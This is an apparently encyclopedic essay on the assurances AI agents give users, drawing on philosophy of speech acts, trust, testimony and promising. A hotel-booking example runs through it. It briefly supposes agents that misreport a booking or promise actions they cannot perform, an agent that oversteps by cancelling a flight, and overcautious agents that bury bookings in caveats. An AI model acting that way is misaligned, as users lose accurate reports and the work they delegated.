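# Assurances given by autonomous agents to the users they act for

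## What an assurance is and who gives it to whom

An assurance, in ordinary English, is something one party tells or shows another so that the other can rely on it. For example, a plumber says the leak is fixed, or a bank says a transfer will arrive on Friday. AI agents now give assurances too. An AI agent is a program, today usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks with tools such as a browser, a calendar or a payment system. When it finishes or postpones a task, it reports the task's status to the user (the person it works for). The user then acts on that report, often without checking it, because checking everything would undo most of the benefit of handing the task over. Philosophers and engineers have both tried to work out when it is reasonable to rely on such reports, but they do not all mean the same thing by "assurance".

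A user tells an agent, "Book a refundable room for the 12th and cancel it if my meeting moves." A minute later the agent answers, "The room is booked. It is refundable. I'll cancel it if the meeting moves." The user then stops thinking about the booking.

The three sentences in the answer differ in kind. "The room is booked" reports something the agent did. "It is refundable" describes the hotel's terms, which the agent did not write and cannot change. "I'll cancel it if the meeting moves" is a promise to do something later if a condition is met.

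They also fail in different ways. The report is false if the agent booked the wrong date, such as the 21st, or made no booking, perhaps because the payment page timed out and it mistook the previous page for a confirmation. The agent's own record of its actions ought to contain the booking, so the report can be checked against it. The claim about refunds can fail even if the agent did everything properly. The hotel's page may be out of date, or the hotel may give refunds only up to 48 hours before arrival, which makes the claim partly true but useless to someone whose meeting moves on the 11th. The undertaking can't be checked against anything that has already happened. It fails if the meeting moves and the booking stands. The agent may also have been unable to keep it from the start, because it has no access to the calendar or stops running when the conversation ends. Nobody finds that out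 unless the meeting moves, but the user is still worse off because she set no reminder of her own.

### Saying something as doing something

In philosophy of language, a speech act, or illocutionary act, is something a person does in saying something, such as telling, promising or warning. Searle's *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* lists twelve ways these acts differ and classifies them mostly by three of those.

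Searle distinguishes speech acts partly by their point. A description is meant to represent how something is, while a promise is meant to put the speaker under an obligation. He also distinguishes them by direction of fit, which he explains with an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man goes round a supermarket with a shopping list from his wife, and a detective follows him, writing down everything he takes. At the door the two lists are identical. If the detective later realises that the man bought pork chops and not bacon, he can fix his mistake by changing the word on his list. The shopper can't fix his own mistake that way, because his actions were supposed to match his list.

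The agent's second sentence belongs with the detective's list, because the agent can correct it by withdrawing it if the rate turns out to be non-refundable. The third belongs with the shopper's list. If the meeting moved yesterday and the booking still stands, rewording the sentence doesn't help, because the user needs the booking cancelled. The first sentence is slightly harder to place. As a report it has the detective's direction of fit, but it reports on a request, and requests have the shopper's direction of fit. If "the room is booked" is false, the statement is wrong and the task is undone, so an agent that apologises and corrects the statement still hasn't booked the room.

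Searle's remaining main dimension is the state of mind that the speaker expresses. A statement expresses a belief and a promise expresses an intention. Having that belief or intention is the act's sincerity condition, but an insincere speaker still expresses it. This is why "I promise to come but I don't intend to" sounds absurd, while "he promised to come but didn't intend to" sounds normal. Searle also notes that acts with the same point vary in strength, from "I guess" to "I solemnly swear". Agents' prose varies in this way too, and a careful user has reason to act differently on "it should be refundable" than on "it is refundable".

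J. L. Austin, whose earlier classification Searle was trying to repair, had sorted the ways in which speech acts fail. EBSCO's *How to Do Things with Words by John Langshaw Austin* explains that a misfire is an attempt that leaves the act void, whereas an abuse is a real act with a defect, such as the speaker lacking the intention it calls for. A lying promise is an abuse. It is still a promise, and the person who received it has a real complaint. A spectator who shouts "out!" at a baseball game misfires, because he lacks the umpire's position. Searle thinks promising requires no such position. He writes that a speaker need only follow the rules of language to promise to come and see you.

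When an agent says "I'll cancel it" and then does nothing, either something made a commitment and broke it, or the words were never a commitment. The user loses the same amount of money in both cases, but her grounds for complaint are different.

### The agent, the user and the deployer

"Agent" has two meanings. In law and economics, an agent is someone who acts for another person, called the principal, as an attorney does when selling a house for a client. In computer science, an agent is a system that acts by itself, choosing its own steps towards a goal. Israelsen and Ahmed (2018), in *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right*, a survey of ways machines can influence their users' trust, define an artificially intelligent agent in the second sense. It acts on a goal, its own or one from outside, and has at least one capability from a list that includes planning and perception.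 This definition covers both an assembly-line robot and HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, whose words give the paper its title. Israelsen and Ahmed also bring in the older sense of acting for someone, by assuming that the user delegates whatever autonomy the agent has. They treat an agent as self-directed to the extent that it can meet the user's "intent frame" (her goals, plans and constraints), by whatever means. The hotel agent is an agent in both senses, because it acts by itself on the user's behalf.

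Acting for someone takes discretion, even in errands that seem to need none. Annette Baier's 1986 article *Trust and Antitrust*, which brought trust back into moral philosophy, analyses trusting as letting someone look after a thing one cares about, with some freedom to judge how. A reader for the journal objected that a child sent to post a letter has no such freedom. Baier replied that life is full of surprises, and that in Washington on Inauguration Day the mailboxes were sealed. An agent asked to cancel a hotel room can meet surprises too. The meeting might move by an hour, or to the 13th, when the same hotel still has rooms. An agent can also fail by doing too much. Baier's example is a babysitter who decides to repaint the nursery purple, and who is untrustworthy as a babysitter however kindly she means it. An agent that cancelled the user's flight along with the room would be untrustworthy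 in the same way.

The third party is the deployer, the organisation that puts the agent into service and sets its instructions and tools, such as a travel site, the user's employer or a software company. The deployer decides whether the agent can read the calendar and whether anything keeps running after the chat window closes, so it often determines in advance whether the agent can do what its third sentence says. The user normally sees none of this. Sometimes the user is also the deployer, running an agent on her own machine. When they are separate, their interests sometimes diverge. A travel site that earned more on non-refundable rates, for example, would have some reason to leave the agent's wording on refunds vague. At least two parties could therefore be said to have given the assurance, the agent that produced the words and the deployer that put it in a position to produce them.

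### Three uses of one word

"Assurance" can name the act of assuring, as when an agent says "I'll cancel it". It can also name the confidence the hearer gains. Hobbes used this second sense when he wrote that, in a state of nature, whoever performs his side of a bargain first "has no assurance the other will performe after", a passage reprinted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008). Both parties have already given their word, but the first performer still lacks well-founded confidence, because Hobbes thought words too weak to hold people without some power to punish them. In verification and validation, the engineering discipline of checking systems against their requirements, an assurance is structured evidence on whether a system works as its designers specified. Israelsen and Ahmed call this "hard assurance". They reserve "soft assurance" for signals that designers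 mean to affect a user's trust and behaviour, and their own formal definition includes any property or behaviour of an agent that can raise or lower trust.

An agent's act of assuring, the user's confidence and the evidence can each occur without the others. A user whom agents have let down before may read the agent's assurance and still ring the hotel. The hotel's confirmation email may reassure her when the agent has said nothing. A log entry with a booking reference is good evidence, but it reassures nobody if it is never opened. The act can occur without the confidence because, as Searle argues, statements and promises are not by definition attempts to produce an effect in the hearer. A promise to a sceptic is therefore still a complete promise. Confidence without evidence is more worrying, and a well-turned sentence can produce a great deal of it. HAL, for example, says "I can assure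 you now, very confidently" after killing most of the crew.

It is clearer to use "confidence" for what the user feels and "assurance" for what an agent says, does or shows that bears on whether the user should rely on the agent.

A prediction, like an undertaking, is about the future, but it describes what the speaker expects to happen and doesn't commit the speaker to making it happen. If someone says "Your meeting will probably stay on the 12th" and the meeting moves, the speaker was only mistaken. When the speaker says "I'll cancel it", the hearer can hold them to it. English does little to distinguish predictions from undertakings, because it uses "will" for both.

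Austin lists "guarantee" with "promise" and "pledge" among the verbs that commit the speaker. In commerce, a guarantee usually adds a remedy, such as a refund if the thing fails. The word can also mean that the outcome cannot fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* uses it in this sense when it says that if there were some guarantee that people would come through for us, we would not need to trust them. An assurance in the ordinary sense leaves a risk, which the speaker asks the hearer to accept.

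Reassurance is meant to relieve the hearer's worry, and it succeeds if the worry goes away. "Don't worry, everything's taken care of" might leave the user calmer than the agent's three sentences did, but it tells her less because it mentions no booking, terms or condition. One can ask of any such message what would make it false or broken. That question has clear answers for the three sentences, as the timed-out payment page and the uncancelled room showed, but hardly has one for "everything's taken care of."

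### Trust and reliance

The user who closes her laptop is relying on the agent. The philosopher Richard Holton holds that to rely on something is to plan on its happening, which people can do despite having doubts. People rely on alarm clocks and bookshelves in this sense. Most philosophers hold that trust is reliance plus something else, but disagree about what.

An article in The Conversation compares how people feel when a person lets them down and when a device fails. If someone agreed to water a bed of prize tulips during the owner's holiday and carelessly let them die, the owner might rightly feel betrayed. If the tulips died because an automatic sprinkler failed to come on, the owner might be disappointed but would be wrong to feel betrayed.

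For Baier, trust differs from mere reliance because it depends on the other person's good will. After someone has poisoned food in the local shop, customers may still rely on the shop because they think guards will frighten off poisoners or because the shopkeeper wants his profits, without trusting anyone. Those who trust, Baier writes, "can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". Kant's neighbours, who set their clocks by his walks, would have been disappointed but not let down if he had slept in one day.

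Later writers mostly dropped the middle term, being let down, and made vulnerability to betrayal the mark of trust. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* argues that this was a serious misreading. An author who misses an agreed deadline lets the journal's editor down and may annoy the editor, but it would be wrong to call this betrayal. If the author writes the promised paper and sends it to a rival journal, the editor may feel betrayed, because their arrangement called for loyalty. The same distinction matters for software. It may be far-fetched to say that a booking agent betrayed its user, but she might still have been let down, in which case she was not merely relying on it as she relies on her alarm clock.

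The account of trust as reliance on good will has also drawn objections. A confidence trickster relies on his victim's good will without trusting her. People also trust strangers without assuming that the strangers wish them well. To cover AI agents, the account would have to explain the good will of a program, or else of the company behind it.

Katherine Hawley explains trust in terms of commitment rather than good will. *Commitment in cases of trust and distrust* sets out and criticises her account. On this account, to trust someone to do something is to believe that she has a commitment to do it and to rely on her to meet it. To distrust her is to believe that she has the commitment but not rely on her to meet it. Commitments may be explicit or implicit, weighty or trivial, and some come with a role. Where there is no commitment, neither trust nor distrust is appropriate. Suppose two armed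 strangers meet in the desert of the Wild West, where everyone knows that anything goes. Each may try to predict whether the other will shoot, and may be very confident of the answer, but can only predict it. Hawley (2015), in *Featured Philosop-her*, gives a more everyday example. If I trust my colleague to remind me of a meeting and she doesn't, the fault is mine, because reminding me wasn't her job.

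A person can trust someone to keep a commitment made to somebody else. In another of Hawley's cases, your daughter's friend makes her a promise to stay until the end of a party and drive her home, and you drink several glasses of wine because you trust the friend to keep it. A colleague who arranges a dinner around the user's hotel booking is in much the same position.

*Commitment in cases of trust and distrust* gives a counterexample to Hawley's definition of distrust. Ethel needs someone to water her plants. Alice and Alistair both offer, and Ethel picks Alistair because he has been having a hard time and needs a distraction. She knows that Alice has promised and does not rely on her, so by Hawley's definition she distrusts Alice, which is plainly wrong. The paper revises the definition so that distrust means not relying on someone because of reservations about whether she can be relied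 upon. This seems right, and it applies to agents too. A user who cancels the room herself because she is already on the hotel's site has not shown distrust of the agent.

Hawley (2019), in *How to be trustworthy*, takes trustworthiness to consist in avoiding unfulfilled commitments. Someone can fall short of this without being dishonest, as when a very nice person who cannot say no takes on too much and misses her deadlines. People with the opposite vice only ever offer to try, and never volunteer information for fear of getting it wrong. AI agents can have either fault. One agent might say "I'll cancel it" with no access to a calendar, while another might attach so many caveats to every booking that the user gains little by delegating the task.

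Hawley also holds that anyone who asserts something promises to speak truthfully, and keeps or breaks that promise by making the assertion. If she is right, all three of the agent's sentences carry commitments. The agent has already met or broken the first two commitments by the time the user reads the sentences, while the third stays open until the meeting is moved or the 12th passes.

This account suits the hotel case better than Baier's, since the user can ask what the agent is committed to without first deciding whether it wishes her well. The difficulty about machines remains, because trust in Hawley's sense requires only that the user believe there is a commitment, and she may be wrong. Computer scientists have a thinner notion of commitment, which Singh (1999) worked out for systems of interacting agents in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, and software can have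 such commitments by design. But if an agent has no commitments of the kind Hawley means, the user who closed her laptop made the same mistake as the person waiting for a colleague's reminder, and her trust was misplaced before anything went wrong.

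## Assuring someone that something is true

"The room is booked" and "It is refundable" both tell the user that something is true. Philosophers call any statement of this kind testimony, whether or not it is made in court. People get most of what they know about history, medicine and each other from testimony, and they check little of it. Philosophers disagree about why someone saying something is a reason to believe it. They developed their answers for human speakers, so suppose the user calls the hotel herself and a receptionist tells her that her rate is refundable.

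Faulkner (2021) points out in *The presumption of assurance* that speakers give testimony intentionally, for reasons of their own, so a hearer needs a reason to accept it. Relying on eyesight or memory does not raise quite the same question. A receptionist who quotes a rate, for example, may have looked it up, or she may be guessing to end the call.

### Treating what someone says as evidence

On the evidential view, the caller weighs the receptionist's words as evidence, along with the hotel's website and her own experience of other hotels. Schmitt's *The Assurance View of Testimony* sets out the simplest version of this view before criticising the rival theory. In this version, the caller believes that the receptionist's statement indicates that the rate is refundable, and infers that it is. She needs grounds for that belief, which normally come from experience.

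The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* explains that philosophers who demand such grounds want to rule out gullibility. If these grounds weren't required, a reader could justifiably believe any blogger she had no particular reason to doubt. But people often seem justified in believing strangers. If you arrive in a new country and someone in the street tells you that your hotel is three blocks away, you seem justified in believing them, although you know almost nothing about them or about how honestly people there give directions. Defenders of the evidential view reply that the context provides more evidence than this example suggests. That is plausible for the receptionist, who answers the hotel's own phone, can presumably see its rates and has little to gain by inventing one.

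Other philosophers think the relevant evidence is the speaker's. If your friend can see a long queue at the taco truck and tells you that the truck is busy, your belief rests on what your friend sees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case that challenges this view. Two detectives each tell you that exactly one person robbed a restaurant. One has excellent evidence that it was Steph alone, and the other has excellent evidence that it was Seth alone, but neither mentions a name. You seem justified in believing that there was exactly one robber. But if you had inherited both detectives' evidence, it would conflict and would not support that belief.

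### Treating what someone says as an assurance

Angus Ross argued in 1986 that a speaker gives her hearer a reason to believe her that differs in kind from ordinary evidence. Richard Moran developed the idea in *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005), and philosophers now call it the assurance theory or assurance view. In this narrow sense, a speaker gives an assurance when she openly accepts responsibility for the truth of what she tells someone.

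Ross and Moran begin with the fact that people speak deliberately. *Why Take Our Word For It?* (Maitra and Nolan 2008), an unpublished draft that attacks the theory, illustrates the point with a barometer. Its reading is evidence of the air pressure, but if you discover that someone is entering the readings by hand, you have to ask why he is doing it. A footprint likewise loses its value for a detective who learns that somebody put it there to be found. Moran argues that if speech were only evidence, hearers would have to regard it as "doctored evidence", because speakers produce it to make them believe something. Yet people usually believe what they hear without this suspicion, so he concludes that speech must give them some other kind of reason to believe it.

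An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry uses an example from Kant to show how assuring someone might differ from giving them evidence. If I pack a suitcase in front of you so that you will think I am leaving town, I have planted evidence without inviting you to notice or understand what I am doing. If I tell you "I am leaving town", I invite you to understand and believe me, and I take responsibility for its being true.

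The theory builds on an analysis of telling that Paul Grice published in 1957. As Faulkner states it, the receptionist tells the caller that the rate is refundable if she intends the caller to believe it, and to do so because the caller recognises this intention. This makes telling narrower than asserting, since people sometimes assert things as a joke or to hurt someone, without wanting anyone to believe them.

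Moran saw a gap in this. We do not normally treat another person's wish that we do something as a reason to do it, and it is hard to see why a wish that we believe something should be any different. His answer was that the receptionist also presents herself as accountable for the truth of what she says, and the caller recognises that she is doing so. According to a review of Moran's 2018 book *The Exchange of Words* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, this gives the caller a right to complain if the statement is false or if the receptionist cannot back it up. The reviewer illustrates the difference with beer. If you watch your host walk to the fridge for another one, you have evidence that there is beer in the fridge, but he has not made himself responsible for your believing it, as he would have by telling you.

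Schmitt reads Moran as holding that a speaker's assurance makes her words count as a reason for belief at all, and that whether the reason is good depends on whether she was sincere and had done enough to find out. A receptionist who never looked at the tariff gives the caller a reason, but a bad one.

Ross describes the speaker as offering a guarantee, while Edward Hinchman, in *Telling as Inviting to Trust* (2005), describes her as inviting the hearer to trust her. Suppose a man looks as if he needs to know the time, and a woman tells him it is noon. In Hinchman's view, he slights her if he thinks she has given him no reason at all to believe it. Someone who overhears her and is unmoved does not necessarily slight her, because she offered that person nothing. The man does not slight her either if he has seen her bang her watch against a lamp-post, because then he doubts only the watch.

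Hinchman therefore changes the content of the speaker's intention. The speaker intends the hearer to gain an entitlement to believe her simply by recognising that intention. If he refuses, she has still told him, but her aim has failed. Hinchman thinks that either party can commit what Austin called an abuse, the speaker if she cannot live up to the hearer's trust, and the hearer if he treats her words as something he merely overheard.

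Benjamin McMyler adds an account of the hearer's state of mind. In a passage that Faulkner quotes, he says that trusting someone to do something involves believing that she will do it. A "second-personal" reason, one that arises between speaker and addressee, justifies this belief. A hearer who trusts in this way has not reached her own conclusion. Faulkner agrees that trust belongs in the theory but denies that it is a belief, and this difference matters when speakers lie.

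The argument from deliberateness is weaker than the theory it introduced. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that Moran's planted footprint seems suspect only because we imagine someone planting it to mislead. Someone who leaves the porch light on so that a visitor will know she is at home has also produced evidence deliberately, and the visitor has no reason to distrust it. So speakers' intention to influence us does not show that their words are something other than evidence, and the assurance theory needs a different argument for that claim.

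### The eavesdropper

Jennifer Lackey's best-known objection to the theory relies on a story about office gossip, which Schmitt quotes in full. Ben and Kate think they are alone in their office building. Ben tells Kate that their boss is having an affair with an intern. Earl is eavesdropping and comes to believe it too, solely because Ben said it. Ben is right and has excellent grounds. Kate and Earl know the same things about Ben's reliability, and neither has any reason to doubt him.

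Ben gave his assurance only to Kate. If that assurance is what justifies her belief, her belief should be better justified than Earl's, but it does not seem to be. Similarly, a colleague who hears the receptionist over the phone's loudspeaker seems to have as much reason as the caller to believe that the rate is refundable.

Ross and Hinchman can reply that Kate's relation to Ben differs from Earl's. If Kate refused to believe Ben, she would challenge his authority, and he could feel slighted. She would also be entitled to resent him if he proved untrustworthy. Lackey doubts that Earl differs from Kate even in these respects. Schmitt thinks they do differ, since only Kate can complain that Ben went back on an offer he made to her. But he agrees with Lackey that the differences have no bearing on whether the boss is having an affair, and so do not make Kate's belief better justified than Earl's.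 This seems right, because Kate's right to complain does not make the story more likely to be true, even though it would help her if the story were false.

Moran instead accepts that Earl gets a reason too, but insists that this reason depends on Ben's having assured somebody. If you overhear a voice say "The rain in Spain falls mainly on the plain", you cannot treat it as information about Spanish weather until you know whether the speaker is telling anyone anything. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains Moran's position by comparing it to a speed limit. Only the police may enforce the limit, but because they may, everyone on the road can expect most drivers to keep roughly to it. Likewise, only Kate may complain to Ben, but Earl can infer that Ben is unlikely to have exposed himself to complaint without good grounds.

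Schmitt questions whether the eavesdropper's reason depends on an assurance even in this way. Suppose you overhear someone answer a question and believe the answer. You later learn that he was taking an oral exam, so he was not assuring anyone of anything. You might become less confident if he was a beginner facing the hardest question, but you would not necessarily conclude that you never had a reason to believe him.

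The eavesdropper is therefore a serious problem for anyone who holds that an assurance gives only the addressee a reason to believe it, as the reviewer takes Hinchman and McMyler to do. Moran avoids this problem but faces another. If Earl can infer that what Ben said is probably true from the fact that Ben is open to complaint, then Ben's assurance works for Earl much as evidence does, and it is not obvious why it should work differently for Kate.

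### What giving one's word adds

Some people are sincere, willing to answer for what they say, and usually wrong. Maitra and Nolan imagine Dean assuring Irene that a certain tree is a scribbly gum. If Irene has ample evidence that Dean knows nothing about trees, she does not come to know what the tree is, even if he solemnly gives his word and she readily accepts it. If she has evidence that he is reliable about trees, he can "just say it", and her evidence is enough for her to know. The assurance does not seem to contribute anything in either case.

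Defenders of the theory have responded by also requiring the speaker to be reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony* attribute this requirement to later work by Hinchman and Moran, and report Lackey's reply that it is then unclear what the assurance adds. Kallestrup (2020), in *The Epistemology of Testimonal Trust*, tries to escape this dilemma by separating two kinds of reason. An assurance can make a claim reasonable to believe without making it probable, and a speaker's reliability can do the reverse. On this account, the assurance does add something, but the likelihood of truth still has to come from the speaker's reliability.

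Schmitt argues that the reason an assurance gives is practical. Suppose you accept someone's invitation to trust him about the weather in Portland, and a third person then credibly threatens to hurt you if you do. You now have a strong reason not to trust him, just as you might have a reason to miss a dinner after accepting an invitation to it. But the threat doesn't make his report any less likely to be true. Schmitt concludes that a reason a threat can outweigh in this way is not a reason to think the report true.

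An offer to take responsibility looks more promising than an invitation because it is closer to a guarantee, but Schmitt finds a problem with its timing. By the time the receptionist finishes her sentence, she has either checked the rate or she hasn't, and nothing the caller accepts can change that. She can only offer to take the consequences if she turns out to have spoken carelessly, and someone who had chosen an answer by tossing a coin could make the same offer.

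Maitra and Nolan also question whether a speaker takes over part of the responsibility for what the hearer comes to believe. In their example, Betsy tells Irene that the Goulburn Road is a short cut on the way from Canberra to Sydney. Irene tells Dean, who is driving, and they get hopelessly lost. Dean will not think much of the excuse "But Betsy told me". It would be much better if Irene could add that Betsy had always given her good directions. Yet if Betsy had taken over part of the responsibility for Irene's belief, the bare excuse ought to have deflected some of the blame. One might reply that Dean blames Irene for what she told him, so Maitra and Nolan change the case. Irene now drives, says nothing and takes the wrong turning, and Dean still blames her. The example is less damaging than they suppose, however, because Irene and Betsy can both be answerable for the mistake, Irene to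 Dean and Betsy to Irene.

Maitra and Nolan's example of a hill walk is harder to answer. Betsy has assured Dean and Irene that one route is the best way up, but it looks unpromising from the bottom. They have to decide how much weight to give her word and how much to give what they can see. On the evidential view, both are evidence, so they can weigh one against the other. If Betsy's word is not evidence, the assurance theorist needs to explain how to weigh it against what they can see, which is. Maitra and Nolan find no such explanation in the theory.

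They propose instead that a speaker stakes her reputation. When Irene learns that Dean has bet money on rain tomorrow, she has some evidence that it will rain, because he stands to lose if it does not. Telling someone something is like placing a bet in which the stake is the speaker's chance of being believed next time. This explains why people take a friend's word more readily than a passer-by's, since the friend has more to lose by misleading them, and why readers are wary of anonymous sources. It also explains what "take my word for it" adds to a sentence: the speaker offers to lose more if she is wrong. An eavesdropper can take the stake into account just as the addressee can.

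The proposal keeps much of what attracted people to the assurance theory. Speaking is still a free act that exposes the speaker to consequences, but hearers treat that exposure as evidence. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews says much the same about Moran's own account. Many philosophers use "reason" and "evidence" interchangeably, and in that usage an assurance is a distinctive kind of evidence.

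According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Moran and McMyler argue against this reduction that hearers could not acquire a right to complain about false testimony if testimony were only evidence. Hearers do have this right, and evidence alone does not confer it, since a wrong barometer reading gives nobody a right to complain to the barometer. But Moran himself holds that only the addressee gets the right, while everyone within earshot gets a reason to believe the speaker, so on his own account someone can have the reason without the right. The caller may therefore have evidence that her rate is refundable and, separately, a claim against the receptionist if it is not, and the assurance theory explains the claim better than it explains the evidence.

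### Why believe an assurance that may be empty?

A liar does everything the theory describes. She intends her hearer to believe her, and to do so because he recognises that intention, and she presents herself as accountable for the truth. An honest person who lacks the authority to speak on the matter, meaning the knowledge needed to take responsibility for it, does the same. Faulkner calls both kinds of assurance empty. The caller would recognise the same intentions in a lying receptionist as in an honest one, so recognising them cannot be her whole reason for belief. The caller must also take the receptionist at her word, and the theory must include a reason for her to do so.

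If the caller's reason is that she believes the receptionist to be honest and well informed, it depends on whatever supports that belief, which might be evidence about this receptionist or some general ground for thinking that people usually tell the truth. Again, the assurance itself does not give her the reason. Faulkner thinks that McMyler's version cannot prevent this. If the caller's trust is a belief based on recognizing what the receptionist is doing, it depends on a recognition that a liar can also produce.

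On Faulkner's own account, a caller who trusts the receptionist for the truth relies on her and expects her to tell the truth at least partly because of that reliance. Expecting this of her is not enough for trust, because people can expect good behaviour while preparing to be disappointed. Trust also requires thinking well of the other person. The caller presumes that the receptionist will see the caller's need as a reason to tell the truth, and that she will act on it.

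The caller can presume this without ever having the thought. She presumes it in the sense that her trust would make no sense without it, and she would have to acknowledge it if she reflected fully on what she was doing. Evidence does not constrain a presumption in the same way as a belief, so she can keep thinking well of the receptionist, up to a point, even when the evidence suggests otherwise.

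Faulkner then compares a good case with a bad one, which the caller may be unable to tell apart. In the good case, the receptionist knows that the rate is refundable, sees that the caller needs to know, and tells her partly for that reason. The caller's presumption is true, and it connects her belief to what the receptionist knows. Faulkner calls this connection "anchoring" and says the caller has a justifying reason. In the bad case, the receptionist is lying or does not know whether the rate is refundable. The presumption is false, and there is no knowledge for it to connect her belief to. The caller's belief is still reasonable from her point of view, but it is unjustified and probably false.

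To show that this is not special pleading for testimony, Faulkner argues that ordinary evidence needs presumptions too. People who have often seen smoke with fire infer fire from smoke. Cheese consumption in the United States has also risen and fallen with the number of people who die tangled in their bedsheets, but nobody should infer one from the other. Someone who treated every correlation alike would be right about the fire but would not know that there was one, because he does not distinguish real connections from coincidences. Knowledge by induction therefore seems to require some grasp of the connection. But small children know that smoke means fire without having beliefs about explanatory connections, so Faulkner concludes that they presume one.

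Faulkner's answer explains how a lie can give someone a reason without giving her a good one. It is less helpful to a caller who wants to know whether her own reason is good. Faulkner traces the capacity for trust mainly to optimism about other people. He allows that evidence matters too, since trust flourishes where people tend to tell the truth and the risk of thinking well of them is tolerable. A defender of the evidential view will say that this tolerable risk is what makes the caller's belief reasonable, and that her optimism only explains why she didn't stop to think about the risk.

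### What the receptionist needs

On the simplest evidential view, the receptionist needs to be reliable, and the caller needs some reason to think she is. Her sincerity helps only by making her more reliable. Philosophers discuss a creationist schoolteacher who teaches evolution from good textbooks without believing it, and many think her pupils still learn about evolution from her.

According to Maitra and Nolan, staking a reputation provides evidence only if the speaker has a reputation she wants to keep and is free to stay silent. Someone who speaks at gunpoint or in their sleep isn't free in this way, so they don't stake their reputation on what they say.

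Moran requires the receptionist to be answerable, which takes knowledge as well as willingness. In a passage that Maitra and Nolan quote, he says that the speaker can take responsibility for the hearer's belief only if both assume she has the relevant knowledge, trustworthiness and reliability. Hinchman similarly holds that a hearer whose belief is challenged can demand a reason from the person who told him, and that she has culpably misled him if she has none.

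In *Problems of sincerity* (2005), Moran notes that philosophers often treat a speaker's sincerity as a fallible guarantee of access to what she believes, but he thinks it involves more than that. The reviewer of his later book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews finds two kinds of sincerity in it. A speaker can be sincere in believing what she says and in having the justification she presents herself as having. A receptionist who firmly believes that every rate is refundable, but only pretends to have checked this one, is sincere about her belief but insincere about her grounds, which matter most to the caller. Putriningrum, in *The Importance of Sincerity*, objects that sincerity does not guarantee access to a speaker's commitment to her own words, so an assurance by itself is weak support.

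A speaker can also tell someone something without giving an assurance. "It should be refundable, I think" is still an assertion, but the reviewer argues that an assurance in Moran's sense can't be hedged. Schmitt, however, thinks that assurances come in degrees and that a firmer one gives a better reason to believe, other things being equal. Either way, the caller has less to complain about if she heard the hedge and relied on the rate anyway.

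Hinchman's analysis requires each party to have thoughts about the other's thoughts about intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection from developmental psychology, where research suggests that most children cannot do this until they are about five or six. Yet younger children learn from what their parents tell them, and they tell their parents where their toys are. An assurance in Hinchman's sense may therefore be only one of the ways people tell each other things.

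Faulkner's good case also requires that the hearer's need move the speaker. Suppose a bored receptionist reads "refundable" off the correct screen and would not care if the caller lost her money. The receptionist is reliable and will answer for the statement if the manager asks, so on both the evidential view and Moran's she has given the caller a good reason. But she fits neither of Faulkner's two cases neatly, because she has the knowledge that the caller presumes but not the motive.

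## Assuring someone about what you will do

Suppose the caller now mentions that her train gets in late, and the receptionist answers, "I'll hold your room until midnight." This is a promise about what the receptionist will do, so she can't look it up as she could the rate. Philosophers call the person who makes a promise the promisor and the person who receives it the promisee.

The promise seems to give the receptionist a new obligation to the caller, and to make the caller confident enough of a bed to stop looking for another hotel. Theories of promising differ on which of these explains the other. The obligation itself is also puzzling, because the receptionist seems to have created it just by speaking. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hume compared this to transubstantiation, where a form of words and an intention supposedly change the nature of an object.

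### Scanlon's Principle F

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon tries to explain the obligation by the confidence. In "Promises and Practices" (1990) and again in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he argued that breaking a promise is wrong for the same reason as other ways of unfairly manipulating people. By "assurance" he means the promisee's confidence that the promisor will act. His rule for when giving someone this confidence creates an obligation is called Principle F, and van Roojen, in *Scanlon's Promising Proposal and the Right Kind of Reasons to Believe*, sets out its six conditions. For the receptionist, they are:

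1. She voluntarily and intentionally leads the caller to expect that she will hold the room, unless the caller agrees that she need not.
2. She knows that the caller wants to be assured of this.
3. She speaks in order to assure the caller, and has good reason to think that she has succeeded.
4. The caller knows that the receptionist has these beliefs and intentions.
5. The receptionist intends the caller to know this, and knows that she does.
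6. The caller knows that the receptionist has this knowledge and intention.

If all six conditions are met, the receptionist must hold the room unless the caller consents to her not doing so or she has a special justification.

The last three conditions require both parties to be open about what is going on. If the receptionist lets the caller overhear her telling a colleague to keep the room free, but hides that she meant to be heard, she has planted evidence but has not promised anything, as with Kant's suitcase.

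The conditions also mean that people don't acquire an obligation just by mentioning their plans. In van Roojen's example, I tell you that I'm going to the hardware store, and realise halfway there that only the auto parts shop has what I need. I needn't carry on just because you expect me to. You probably didn't want to be assured of where I was going, and I didn't speak in order to assure you. If I had, Principle F might give me an obligation to go, but I still wouldn't have promised. Van Roojen explains that a promisor assures the promisee specifically by getting her to see that Principle F applies. The caller is confident because she thinks that it would be wrong of the receptionist to give the room away and that the receptionist cares about this.

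Principle F requires the promisee to be confident but doesn't require her to rely on the promise. Judith Jarvis Thomson, by contrast, thought that a promise invites the promisee to plan around it, and on views like hers, breaking a promise wrongs someone only if she loses something by it. Scanlon's case of the guilty secret counts against such views. Harold gets a friend to promise not to tell his new colleagues about an embarrassing incident in his past. He would behave the same way without the promise, so he doesn't rely on it, but the friend would still wrong him by telling.

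The obligation is also stricter than a duty not to mislead. Pomona College's *Hume, Kant, & Nietzsche* (2023), a set of course notes, contrasts Principle F with weaker principles under which someone who has raised a false expectation may correct it with a warning. If the receptionist rings at eleven to say she has given the room away, she may save the caller a wasted taxi ride, but she has still broken her promise.

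### The circularity objection

On Scanlon's account, the caller's confidence and the receptionist's obligation each depend on the other. *Promises and Practices Revisited* (Kolodny and Wallace 2003) makes this objection in four steps, which van Roojen quotes. Principle F can make the caller confident only if it already applies to the receptionist. It applies only if its first condition holds, and that condition holds only if the caller already expects the receptionist to keep the room. So the caller must get her confidence from something other than Principle F.

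Van Roojen replies that "first" can't mean earlier in time, since nothing prevents all the conditions from becoming true at the same time. He thinks the real problem is about evidence. When the caller asks why she should expect the room to be free, the reason she finds is that her expecting it would oblige the receptionist to keep it free. That looks like wishful thinking, where someone believes something because the belief would be useful.

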